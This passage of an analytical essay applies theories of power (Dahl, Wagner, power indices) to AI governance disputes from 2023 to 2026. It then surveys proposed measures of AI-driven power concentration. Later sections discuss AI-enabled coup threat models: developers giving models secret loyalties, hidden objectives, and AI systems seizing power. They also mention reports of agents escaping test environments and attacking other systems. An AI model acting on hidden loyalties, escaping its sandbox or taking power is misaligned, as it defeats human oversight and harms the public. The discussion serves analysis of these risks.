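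Yet the voter with a power of 2 is no happier with 0.4 than with the existing policy. He has a great deal of influence but gains nothing from it, so influence and success can differ widely. If every ideal is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, the proposer's average power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. The proposer's average is higher because his own ideal is acceptable more often than not, and the outcome then moves exactly with it.

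### Whether they measure the same thing

In 2011, Schmidtchen and Steunenberg answered the critics of their index. They denied that "power" has a fixed core of meaning for Braham and Holler to discover, and thought researchers should choose the definition that helps answer their question. They also asked why anyone should care what a player could do if it would never be rational to do it.

They gave the example of three legislators who vote in turn, by majority rule, on raising their own salaries. Each wants the raise but would rather not be seen voting for it. The first to vote can safely vote no, because the other two must then vote yes to get the raise. A traditional index assigns all three the same power, but anyone drafting the rules ought to know that each legislator would want to vote first.

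This is an advantage, but it isn't clearly extra power. The first legislator's vote doesn't decide the result, because the other two votes are enough to pass the raise, whereas either of the other two could defeat the raise by voting no. Voting first is valuable because of what the legislators want, and it would be worth nothing if they all opposed the raise and were happy to say so. Braham and Holler sensibly call this the *value* of an ability, which can change while the ability stays the same.

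Schmidtchen and Steunenberg are right that success is often more useful to know. They quote Laruelle and her colleagues, who argued in 2006 that success is a better basis than decisiveness for choosing the voting rule of a committee that can only accept or reject proposals. But this justifies measuring success, not calling it power. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that averaging over all possible preferences removes the luck. It does if people's preferences are independent, in which case the little brother would do no better than any other outsider. If a researcher includes the resemblance between the brothers' preferences, the little brother's luck returns. The index therefore measures power best when it leaves out the actual pattern of preferences, which it was supposed to take into account.

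So the participants were measuring at least three things, and for some purposes they agreed about which to use. Napel and Widgrén accepted that someone setting fair voting weights for the European Union should ignore governments' current wishes, which can change at the next election. But they wanted to use those wishes to estimate how much influence a country would have over the next few years. Felsenthal and Machover thought a single method should do both, using a voter's influence under the rules alone as a benchmark for its influence in practice.

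The disagreement about the board is also smaller than it looks. The strategic index gives the members 1/4 each when proposals come from outside and zero when the chair makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. The difference comes from who may make proposals and in what order. Those rules are part of the game form, where Braham and Holler located power, but a count of swings leaves them out.

Gaddafi is a harder case for Braham and Holler, because his own wishes seem to have affected what he could buy. But other governments could respond only to what they believed he wanted. If he had sincerely given up weapons and nobody had believed him, he still could not have bought the chemicals. A measure of his power therefore needs to include other people's beliefs about his preferences, and his actual preferences matter only so far as others can detect them.

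## Who could decide about AI systems, 2023 to 2026

A committee's voting rule specifies what each member can do. Disputes over AI systems also have written rules, but these may be incomplete. A company's rules may specify how its directors vote, for example, but not what happens if all its engineers resign. In three recent disputes, over a dismissed chief executive, a regulator's new powers and a supplier's threat to cut off a customer, the tests of power can give very different answers. Neither Dahl, Wagner nor their critics wrote about these cases, so the verdicts are the author's own, based on applying their ideas.

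### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their formal authority was hardly in doubt, because a non-profit controlled the company, and the non-profit's board appointed the chief executive and chose its own members. Microsoft had committed about 13 billion dollars to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. In March 2024, OpenAI said that a law firm, WilmerHale, had reviewed the dismissal and found it within the board's discretion.

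The board had six members, including Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. The other four decided to dismiss Altman. If this required a majority of all six, each of the four was decisive, because any one of them could have prevented the dismissal by refusing.

On the Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research group. OpenAI's employees then threatened in an open letter to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who left. According to press reports, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed it, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only one of those four directors.

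A count like Dahl's in New Haven credits the directors with initiating Altman's dismissal and the employees with initiating his return. Microsoft gets no credit, because it proposed to hire Altman and he went back to OpenAI instead. But Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave more believable by giving them somewhere to go together. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had also said he was open to either result, so Microsoft was likely to succeed whatever happened. The count would miss both that success and Microsoft's influence.

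On the ability view, a claim about power has to specify the outcome. The directors could remove Altman, but apparently not while keeping most of the staff. "The board had the power to dismiss Altman" is true, but anyone who took it to mean that the board could run OpenAI without him would have been wrong by Monday. Dahl wanted claims about power to state its scope in order to prevent this kind of mistake.

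The preference view explains why the two outcomes differed. The directors had the same legal authority on Tuesday as on Friday. If the employees had not cared who ran the company, Altman would probably have stayed dismissed. The directors' own preferences also mattered. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told the company's executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Directors who held to that view could have refused to reinstate Altman even if that left the company with hardly any staff, much as the dying shopkeeper would have refused the robber.

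Yet the employees' wishes alone do not explain the result. Suppose they had wanted Altman back just as much, but no other company had been willing to employ them. Their letter would have been a petition, and the directors could have ignored it at much less cost. What the employees could do made their wishes matter, and Microsoft had added to what they could do. (Other AI companies would have hired many of them anyway, so it is hard to say how much it added.)

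No single employee was decisive, because the directors would have faced almost the same threat if one of the 700 had declined to sign. So a newspaper that wanted to name whoever brought Altman back had to choose among several hundred employees, Microsoft and the directors who finally agreed. Wagner's account describes that choice well, but not the question Microsoft faced over the weekend, which was whether the directors could be made to change their minds. Nadella needed an answer before Altman's return, when there was not yet an outcome to hold anyone responsible for.

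### The European Commission's new powers

Unlike the OpenAI directors, who tested their authority by using it, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has not yet used its powers over AI companies. The EU's AI Act gives it these powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2025, these providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission could not fine them until a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

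*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. Under the Act, the higher figure is the limit, so the fixed sum matters only to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of 600 million.

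Under the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or reduce the fine.

By early December 2026 the Commission had asked providers for information but appears not to have fined any of them or restricted a model. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the first step is always a request for information but that investigations are possible,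 according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Later that month, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, still described the Commission as gathering information.

The Commission therefore scores zero in a count of vetoes, as it did in July 2026, when it had no power to fine these companies. The count will not reflect the change in the law until the Commission acts on it.

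On the ability view, the Commission gained some power on 2 August, but how much depends on what it can find out. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission can't punish a breach that nobody has noticed, but the companies did reply to its first requests for information. If they would not have volunteered the same information, then by Dahl's measure the Commission has some power over what they disclose.

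#### How an unused fine could affect a developer

An unused power can still change behaviour through anticipated reactions. Suppose a developer could be fined up to 600 million euros and is considering an extra round of outside tests that would cost 10 million. If it thinks skipping them carries a one in twenty chance of the full fine, the expected cost of skipping is 30 million, so it pays for the tests. If years pass without any fines and it lowers its estimate to one in a hundred, the expected cost falls to 6 million and it skips them. The tests are worth paying for as long as the developer puts the chance above one in sixty.

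In this invented example, the Commission has the same legal power throughout and never uses it. Its influence disappears because the developer's expectations change. The preference view adds that the developer must care about access to the European market. A company with few European customers might leave rather than change how it tests its models, and the Commission's power to restrict market access would then give it little influence over that company.

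To show that real developers are adjusting, a researcher would need evidence that they would have behaved differently without the Commission's powers. Late launches in Europe may not be such evidence, because other laws could also explain them. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) lists Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots as products that had reached Americans but mostly not the EU. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank, attributes the delays to the EU's technology laws in general, including those on data protection and on making products work together. In July, a month before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act, Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported on research that linked slower launches to data protection rules.

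Britain would be a useful comparison because it kept most of the EU's data protection law when it left but has no AI Act. If a developer released a model in Britain and America on the same day but held it back from the EU, data protection law would be a less likely reason for the delay. The comparison would work best for a developer too small to fall under the EU's special rules for the largest technology platforms. The Act might also lead a developer to test a model more thoroughly but still release it everywhere at once, and launch dates would not reveal that effect.

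Anthropic's dealings with the EU over Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, show how hard it is to interpret a single case. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic had offered access in late May, after lobbying from the EU, and the two sides then spent months arguing over the terms. The White House's restrictions on foreign access also complicated the talks. The timing therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic gave way to the Commission's powers, which had taken effect less than six weeks before 10 September.

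Britain's AI safety institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, although it had no power to fine Anthropic. Neither it nor ENISA received the newer Mythos 5.1. The power to fine was therefore neither necessary for getting access nor sufficient to get the latest version. That power may still have made Anthropic more willing to conclude the talks in September, but the order of events can't establish that.

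Internal documents would be better evidence. A memo citing the AI Act as the reason for postponing a release or adding a test, written before regulators in Brussels had asked any questions, would show that the company was anticipating them. Companies' public explanations are less reliable, since a company that isn't ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator. Friedrich's suggestion of looking for reversals could also help. If the Commission forced one company to withdraw a model, a researcher could check whether other companies changed their practices before being asked.

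#### Blaming the Commission for not acting

Some people already hold the Commission responsible for using its powers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, including with fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations.

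The modest version of Wagner's claim fits this letter, since the signatories say what the Commission can do in order to say what it ought to do. But the strong version fits badly, because they think the Commission is responsible for enforcement even though it cannot yet do all of it.

### OpenAI and Cursor

In August 2026 OpenAI was the one making a threat. It concerned Cursor, a tool that programmers use to write code with AI models from several companies. On 14 August Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company for 60 billion dollars. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated 28 August, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day.

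OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, according to OpenAI's post, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Both companies now belonged to SpaceX. IDC (2026), a market research firm, said OpenAI would benefit commercially, because removing its models from a leading rival tool would strengthen its own coding product, Codex.

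The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. The agreement also widened access to Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, and strengthened the protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). In August OpenAI had also said it would give Cursor no future models, which then included Astra, and that part of the decision does seem to have taken effect for a while.

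#### Who could start, stop or evade the cutoff

OpenAI could start cutting off Cursor's access to its models because its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor opened this period, so the company OpenAI wanted to stop dealing with had given it the opportunity to cancel. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract permitted. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, but nothing suggests that it could insist on a later one.

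The supply could therefore continue only if both sides agreed, much as a proposal passes on some boards only with every vote. SpaceX could not block the cutoff, but it could offer OpenAI something in return for dropping it. OpenAI could drop the cutoff on its own, at least for a time, as it did on 12 November.

Developers could partly evade OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor. They could pay OpenAI directly for access and enter their own key in Cursor, or go through cloud services run by Microsoft and Amazon, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. However, Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) warned that several of Cursor's most convenient features needed models supplied through Cursor itself. OpenAI therefore had much more power over Cursor's built-in service than over what programmers did with OpenAI's models. OpenAI could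 presumably have tried to close these routes too, but it left them open and said it wanted to help the developers affected.

#### Whether OpenAI lost

OpenAI changed its own decision about the cutoff, which nobody had vetoed. A count of initiatives would still record the cutoff as a proposal that OpenAI failed to carry out, since it has no good way to record an actor who stops itself. The new agreement would count as a success for both companies.

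Whether OpenAI got what it wanted depends on why it gave notice. If it wanted to end its dealings with Musk's companies, it failed. If it wanted safer terms, the notice may have worked as a threat, and calling off the cutoff would be part of that success. OpenAI has said only that the two teams made technical progress. Clubic repeats guesses from TechCrunch, for example that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to sell it computing power, but adds that nothing confirms them. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* notes that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. We can't tell from the outcome who conceded more.

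On the preference view, we can at least look for how much Cursor's users would have minded losing OpenAI's models. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said that these models served about 5 per cent of the tool's user traffic, and a co-founder of Anthropic promised more computing power for Anthropic's models in Cursor. If most of the affected users would happily have switched, the cutoff would have done Cursor little harm. But Truell wanted to reassure his customers, and a share of traffic doesn't show how much the affected users would have minded. Musk said he couldn't care less, but we would also expect him to say that if he did care and was about to bargain.

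Wagner's argument about trade applies here. Even if Cursor needed OpenAI less than people had assumed, that alone would not determine whether SpaceX would accept stronger protections. SpaceX had reason to accept them if it valued continued access more than avoiding them, and OpenAI had reason to offer access if it valued the protections and the revenue more than leaving. On this account, the agreement depended on what both companies wanted. It also depended on OpenAI's right to cancel, without which SpaceX could have kept the old terms.

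Many of the programmers were lucky in Barry's sense, since they kept their models without having to act. OpenAI may have feared losing these programmers, in which case their expected reactions helped produce the result, but nobody has shown this.

OpenAI and Truell publicly disagreed mostly about whom developers should blame. OpenAI said that the earlier conduct of Musk's companies had forced its choice, while Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Neither disputed that OpenAI was able to cut off the models, and Truell said he was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter, since it could call off the cutoff.

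### The verdicts compared

The responsibility row below gives the modest version of Wagner's claim.

| Test | Altman's dismissal | The Commission's powers | OpenAI and Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of initiating and vetoing | The directors initiated the dismissal and the employees initiated the return. Microsoft scores nothing. | The Commission scores zero, as it did before it had the powers. | OpenAI's cutoff failed without a veto. Both companies get credit for the new agreement. |
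| Ability view | The directors could dismiss Altman but apparently could not also keep most of the staff. | The Commission can fine providers and seek restrictions, if it learns of a breach. | Either company could end the supply, and neither could continue it alone. Developers could partly evade a cutoff. |
| Preference view | The result depended on the employees' wish to have Altman back and the directors' wish to save the company. | The effect depends on how much providers want European customers and whether they expect fines. | The result depended on what each company stood to gain from a new agreement. |
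| Responsibility view | Observers could credit the employees, Microsoft or the directors with Altman's return. | Campaigners hold the EU responsible for enforcing the Act. | OpenAI blamed Musk's companies, and Truell complained about OpenAI. |
| Why the verdicts differ | Dismissing Altman and running OpenAI without him were separate outcomes, and the second needed the staff. | An unused power produces no successes to count, and evidence that providers anticipate it is weak. | OpenAI's aim is uncertain, so dropping the cutoff may have been a defeat or the result of a successful threat. |

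## Measures of concentrated control over AI systems, 2025 to 2026

Altman's dismissal, the Commission's powers and the Cursor cutoff were separate disputes. A researcher has to compare many actors over several years to tell whether control over AI is becoming more concentrated. Dahl knew of no satisfying way to put such comparisons on one scale, but several writers have tried since 2025.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

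In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) proposed regularly measuring how much power AI gives different groups over one another. They hope the index will broaden debate about AI, just as the Human Development Index broadened debate about national income to include health and education.

Kim and colleagues take their definition of influence from the 2003 edition of Dahl's textbook, written with Bruce Stinebrickner. It defines influence as a relation among human actors in which one actor's wants affect what others do, or are disposed to do, in a direction consistent with those wants. The index therefore uses the definition Dahl reached after Nagel persuaded him to include preferences, but its dimensions come from Dahl's 1957 article. For each pair of actors, A and B, the index would describe A's bases, means and scope, and the degree of A's power, which Dahl called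 its amount. Kim and colleagues add a cost to A and a cost to B.

The definition and the dimensions can conflict. If an AI company's lobbying annoys a parliament so much that it passes stricter rules, the company has negative power by the 1957 formula but no influence by the 2003 definition, because it didn't want stricter rules. The index would have to follow either the formula or the definition.

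The cost to B is also ambiguous. Kim and colleagues describe it in the text as B's cost of complying, but in a diagram caption as B's cost of refusing. A shopkeeper who faces a robber loses his money if he complies and his life if he refuses. The high cost of refusing makes the robber powerful, whereas a high cost of complying would make the shopkeeper less likely to obey. The index needs both costs because B's choice depends on the difference between them.

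Kim and colleagues start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Each group can have power over the other three, which makes 12 relations. With six entries per relation, the index would have 72 entries. They expect to divide the groups further, since a start-up has little in common with a large corporation. If they split the technology sector into ten companies, there would be 13 actors and 156 relations.

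Technology companies' bases of power are money, data, computing power and expertise. They can use these to hire researchers away from universities, pay for research or try to shape the law. Universities train the companies' future staff, and how much power they have depends on how far the companies adopt the universities' priorities. Governments can pass laws and buy AI products, while civil society groups can audit AI systems or take companies to court.

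The paper by Kim and colleagues gives only illustrative indicators and contains no scores. One sample indicator of an actor's means of influencing the political agenda is the number of press releases it issues. A company could issue a hundred press releases that no journalist reads, and Kim and colleagues grant that this number would not fully capture an actor's effect on what the media emphasise.

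Their first judgement is nevertheless that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. They base it on cheaper hardware, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models, which are all changes in the bases of power. But cheaper hardware and widely available models might also help a university or a campaign group that could not afford them before. To support the judgement, one would need evidence of what the companies can now get others to do.

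#### The proposed expert survey

Kim and colleagues recommend using the Delphi method to decide what the index should contain. In this method, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, the organisers summarise the answers and the support for each, and the experts can revise their own. The process ends when the answers stop changing much. An opening round would ask whether the index is feasible. Later rounds would cover which actors and indicators to include, where to find the data, whether the numbers are comparable and who should publish them. Anonymity matters because the experts have power over one another, and someone from a small charity might not want to contradict someone from a large company.

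Hunter also asked well-placed people about power in his study of Atlanta, and the pluralists objected that he had measured reputations rather than power itself. The objection is weaker against experts who only choose indicators, but Kim and colleagues would also ask each group to reflect on its relations with the others. Stable answers can also be wrong. An expert who always adopts the majority's answer, like Dahl's chameleon senator, makes the group look more united without adding any information.

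The paper appeared in conference proceedings in October 2025, and no scores or survey results seem to have followed by late 2026. A separate study, *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), used questionnaires from 53 decision makers to examine how individuals can affect the way an institution responds to events. It concludes with hypotheses for further testing, and the index could not be scored from the views of 53 people.

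### Abilities held in reserve

Kim and colleagues limit the index to "power over" other actors, and to what they call episodic power, meaning power that an actor exercises. They exclude dispositional power, which an actor has even without exercising it.

Applied strictly, this test leaves out a great deal. For example, the index could list the AI Act among the European Commission's means, but it would not count the Commission's power to fine, which the Commission has apparently not used.

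Kim and colleagues' definition is wider than the index's restriction to exercised power. It includes effects on what B is disposed to do, so it covers a company that quietly tests a model more thoroughly because it knows what the Commission wants. They also describe the degree of power as the extent to which A *can* change the probability of B's response, which is an ability. The index would be more consistent and more useful without the restriction.

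Measuring only "power over" causes a different problem. If a company replaces its staff with AI systems, it no longer gets those people to do anything, so its power over them falls, perhaps to nothing. Yet it can now get the same work done without anyone's consent, which surely increases what it can do.

The index could still detect this change in the staff's power over the company. Suppose the staff could once raise the chance of a pay rise from 0.1 to 0.8 by threatening to strike. Dahl's M for the threat was 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If the company can now manage without them, the threat may leave the chance at 0.1, which makes M zero. The company's own score would not rise, so a reader who wanted to know whether it had become more powerful would have to look at the staff's falling score.

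### Definitions of extreme power concentration

Kim and colleagues want to track shifts in power and don't claim that everyone should have the same amount. Other writers have tried to define a degree of concentration that would be catastrophic.

*Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is concerned with a future in which a small number of people have the power to make all the important decisions. This ability is so broad that even a successful coup in a powerful country would not be enough by itself to secure it, because no single institution now makes all the important decisions. Because it uses the word "power", this definition can't explain what power is, and someone still has to judge which decisions are important. Other passages describe a few people actually *making* all these decisions, which is an outcome rather than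 an ability.

The difference matters in a scenario Hadshar invents. A company called Apex has three of the nine seats on a council that directs American AI development. By 2035, AI systems built by Apex and another company draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and control what the other members read. The executives could seize the council outright but don't need to. When the president proposes to block a merger between the two companies, the council's economic models predict disaster, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

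Assume this council decides by simple majority and Apex's three members vote together. If yes and no votes are equally likely, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives the bloc 50/64, or 0.78, and each of the other six members 10/64, or 0.16. Apex is already influential by this measure, but the measure doesn't account for who writes the proposals or what the members believe. If the members sincerely follow their AI advisers, the minutes will show broad agreement. To find out how much power the executives have, a researcher would need to know how the members would have voted with honest advice. Critics of Dahl's work in New Haven faced the same difficulty when they suspected leaders of shaping what people wanted.

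Hadshar's interview with 80,000 Hours includes a future in which elections continue and voters happily choose whichever candidate promises them the most, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. A measure of success might show no problem, since the voters get the candidates they want.

Hadshar's announcement of the article, *New 80k problem profile*, used a shorter definition, in which a small group gains "huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else". The word "unchecked" brings this close to Pettit's idea of domination. The definition would cover a group that could do as it liked with everyone else but chose to leave them alone.

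Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours", including over resistance. They take this from Weber, and like Barry, they describe an ability in terms of what the powerful actor wants. They define concentration as extreme when AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group severely disempowers most people, and this becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

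Stead and Hobbs say that power does harm only when someone uses it to disempower others. A ruler who controlled all advanced AI but had no wish to interfere with anyone, like Pettit's kindly master, would have great power by their definition but might not meet their second condition. That would be a serious gap in a definition meant to guide prevention, because it might be too late to stop him once he changed his mind. They could reply that people who cannot contest his rule are already disempowered. But then the condition is about abilities, and he can meet it without using his power.

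| Source | Resources | Abilities | Outcomes | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Recorded as bases | Implied by "degree" | Required by the limit to exercised power | A's wants must affect B |
| Hadshar's article | Treated as a route to concentration | The power to make all the important decisions | In some passages, a few people make those decisions | None specified |
| Hadshar's announcement | Not mentioned | Unchecked power over everyone else | Not required | None specified |
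| Stead and Hobbs | Treated as a way to acquire power | Securing favoured outcomes, and others' inability to contest them | The disempowerment of most people | The powerful actor's own |

### Shares of computing power and revenue

Market shares are much easier to find than evidence of who could do what, though none of these definitions equates market share with power. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83 per cent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity.

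Each of these figures describes a base of power. Judging Nvidia's power from its share requires knowing what it could make a customer do by refusing to sell. That depends on how soon the customer could find other chips, how much Nvidia needs the sale, and whether governments would allow the refusal. Nvidia may also have little control over a chip after selling it. Comparing its share with TSMC's doesn't show which is more powerful, because TSMC makes the chips that Nvidia designs and each company depends heavily on the other.

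Economists often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. American regulators use it in competition cases, and Kim and colleagues hope that policymakers will use their own index in a similar way. Such a sum can mislead if we treat it as a measure of power, as Riker's example of three voters shows. If they have 50, 49 and 1 per cent of the votes, the sum is 2,500 + 2,401 + 1 = 4,902. If the two smaller voters had 25 per cent each, it would be 3,750, almost a quarter lower, but under majority rule each of the three could do exactly the same as before. Power is usually even harder to infer from shares in a market, where no voting rule connects them to results.

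Revenue has similar faults as a measure. A company may earn a great deal from customers who could leave at any time. Hadshar notes that no company's revenue reaches 1 per cent of world output. Walmart's, the largest, is about $680 billion, or 0.6 per cent of the world's $110 trillion. This overstates what Walmart is free to spend, since much of the money goes to its suppliers.

A share of resources can matter more directly if its owner doesn't depend on anyone else. Hadshar considers a country or company that produces more than half of the world's output and keeps growing faster than the rest of the world. It could eventually own nearly everything, but only if it gave up some of the gains from trade and stopped its technology from spreading. That would require many people inside it to cooperate, unless AI could do their work.

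### Cooperation that AI could replace

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize or hold power have needed help from others who could refuse. A president who orders the army to close parliament needs soldiers to march and officials to keep the government running, so he has to consider what they will accept. If AI systems could do this work and would obey any order, he would no longer have to persuade, pay or frighten so many people.

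A small group might gain control of AI systems in several ways. A government could train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. A developer could give its models a secret loyalty to itself, which they might pass on when they help to build later models. A hostile state, or a company with much better AI than its rivals, could hack the systems.

Stead and Hobbs extend the argument beyond coups. Heads of companies depend on boards and senior executives, and ordinary people have some influence because others need them as workers, customers and soldiers. The OpenAI staff's threat to leave in 2023 worked because the company needed them. If AI systems could have done their jobs, the directors might have let them leave.

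Suppose an illegal order succeeds only if all five of a country's regional commanders carry it out. Each would obey with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The ruler then replaces some or all of them with AI systems.

| Who must carry out the order | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Five commanders who decide independently | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 |
| Two commanders and three AI systems that always obey | 0.8² = 0.64 |
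| Five AI systems that always obey | 1 |
| Five copies of one AI system, which together obey with probability 0.8 | 0.8 |

The weapons may be the same in every row, so a list of them would not show any change in the ruler's power. In the last row, each AI system is as likely to refuse as a commander was, but the order is more than twice as likely to succeed because the copies all make the same choice. Identical choices would be a disadvantage to a ruler who needed only one of the five to obey. The probability that at least one obeys is 0.9997 with five independent commanders, but still 0.8 with five copies.

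On the preference view, the example confirms that a ruler's power depends on what the people around him want. AI systems complicate this because somebody chose how to train them. The calculation uses only the probability that they obey, so we don't need to decide whether they have wants as people do, but it matters who can change that probability. If the ruler can order engineers to retrain the systems overnight, the systems' refusal won't protect anyone for long. If retraining requires the consent of a court and a rival party, he needs their cooperation much as he once needed the commanders'.

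Kim and colleagues define influence as a relation among human actors, so an AI system could enter their index only as one of somebody's bases or means. That entry would be useful only if it recorded which orders the system refuses and who can retrain it. This may be hard to find out if the system has a secret loyalty. According to Hadshar, researchers have trained models to have hidden objectives, though so far only simple ones that are easy to detect. Auditors might detect a subtler loyalty from the training data or the model's internal workings, but only if they are allowed to examine them.

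#### Objections

Small groups seized governments long before AI. Hadshar mentions 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. The plotters needed few active helpers, but they also needed others not to stop them. In Gabon, French troops soon restored the president. So the number of plotters AI could replace may matter less than whether anyone outside the plot could still resist.

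One reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that a plotter would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use people to control them. If the systems had aims of their own, the coup would give them a good opportunity to take power. Hadshar also thinks this danger might discourage some plotters. The danger is a good reason to doubt that the plotter would end up in charge, but everyone else would lose power whether the plotter or the AI systems took over.

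Soldiers who can refuse an order can also mutiny, so an elected government might be safer from ambitious generals if its army consisted of AI systems that reliably followed the law. Whether replacing soldiers concentrates power therefore depends on what the AI systems will do and on how many people have to agree before anyone can change them.

Power may also remain distributed because AI turns out to be less useful to plotters than Davidson and his co-authors fear. Hadshar acknowledges that rivals may keep up with the leading developer, that AI may never become good enough at research or persuasion to give anyone a decisive lead, and that the people and institutions that have power now will defend it. A ruler with an obedient AI army would also still need electricity, chips and someone to repair the machines, so he would depend on engineers instead of soldiers until AI could do all of that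 work.

### Counting the goals a person could achieve

Some researchers ask how many different things a person could achieve, whatever that person wants, instead of what A can get B to do. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures roughly the effective number of goals a person can freely choose to reach, given what they know, how well they can reason and how others behave.

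Suppose a hospital's AI system manages its patients' records. A patient might want to see, correct, transfer or delete his own, and his chances of success would be 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0 respectively. Adding these is the simplest way to combine them, and gives 2.4 goals out of four, or an average of 0.6. If the system explained how to transfer records, and this raised that chance to 0.9, the total would rise to 2.8. The patient would gain this power even if he had no interest in his records.

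Measures of this kind vary the actor's own goals and take other people's behaviour as given. They therefore suit indifferent actors and kindly masters, whose actual wishes are a poor guide to what they could do. Dowding instead kept an actor's wishes fixed and varied everyone else's.

On the board of three, a person can have two goals for any proposal, that it passes or that it fails. At even chances, a person's total is therefore twice his rate of success. The total is 1.75 for the chair, 1.25 for a member and 1 for an outsider, who has no vote and succeeds only by luck. Subtracting 1 from each total gives the values of Dahl's M.

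This is no accident. If p1 is the chance that a proposal passes when someone votes yes, and p2 the chance that it passes when he votes no, then

total = p1 + (1 − p2) = 1 + M

In this simple case, counting achievable goals gives the same result as measuring the difference a vote makes, once we exclude luck.

The total depends on how finely the researcher divides the goals. If "see my records" is replaced with twelve goals, one for each month of the year, the patient's total rises from 2.4 to 13.4, although he can do nothing new. Dahl had the same difficulty in counting the responses within an actor's scope. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which develops a similar measure, suggests relying on statistical data about human goals, so that an AI system need not know what any particular person wants. That would help exclude strange goals, but it would make a measure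 of ability depend partly on what people commonly want.

A total for a whole population can also hide concentration. If one person can achieve ten goals and nine people can achieve none, the total is the same as if each of the ten could achieve one. Detecting this difference requires more than a sum, and *A Fair Objective* distinguishes each individual's power from the aggregate.

Both works propose their measures mainly as objectives for AI systems, which would act to increase people's power in the long run. Nobody seems to have used these measures yet to compare the companies and governments that control AI. To do so, a researcher would have to estimate each actor's chance of achieving many goals, taking into account how other people and AI systems would respond.

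The choice of goals would matter greatly in such a comparison. Suppose one head of state has AI systems that will achieve any of 100 goals for him, and another has systems that will achieve 95 of them but refuse the five that would let him abolish elections. The totals differ by only five, but most people would much rather live under the second leader. To reflect that, the researcher would have to weight those five goals more heavily.
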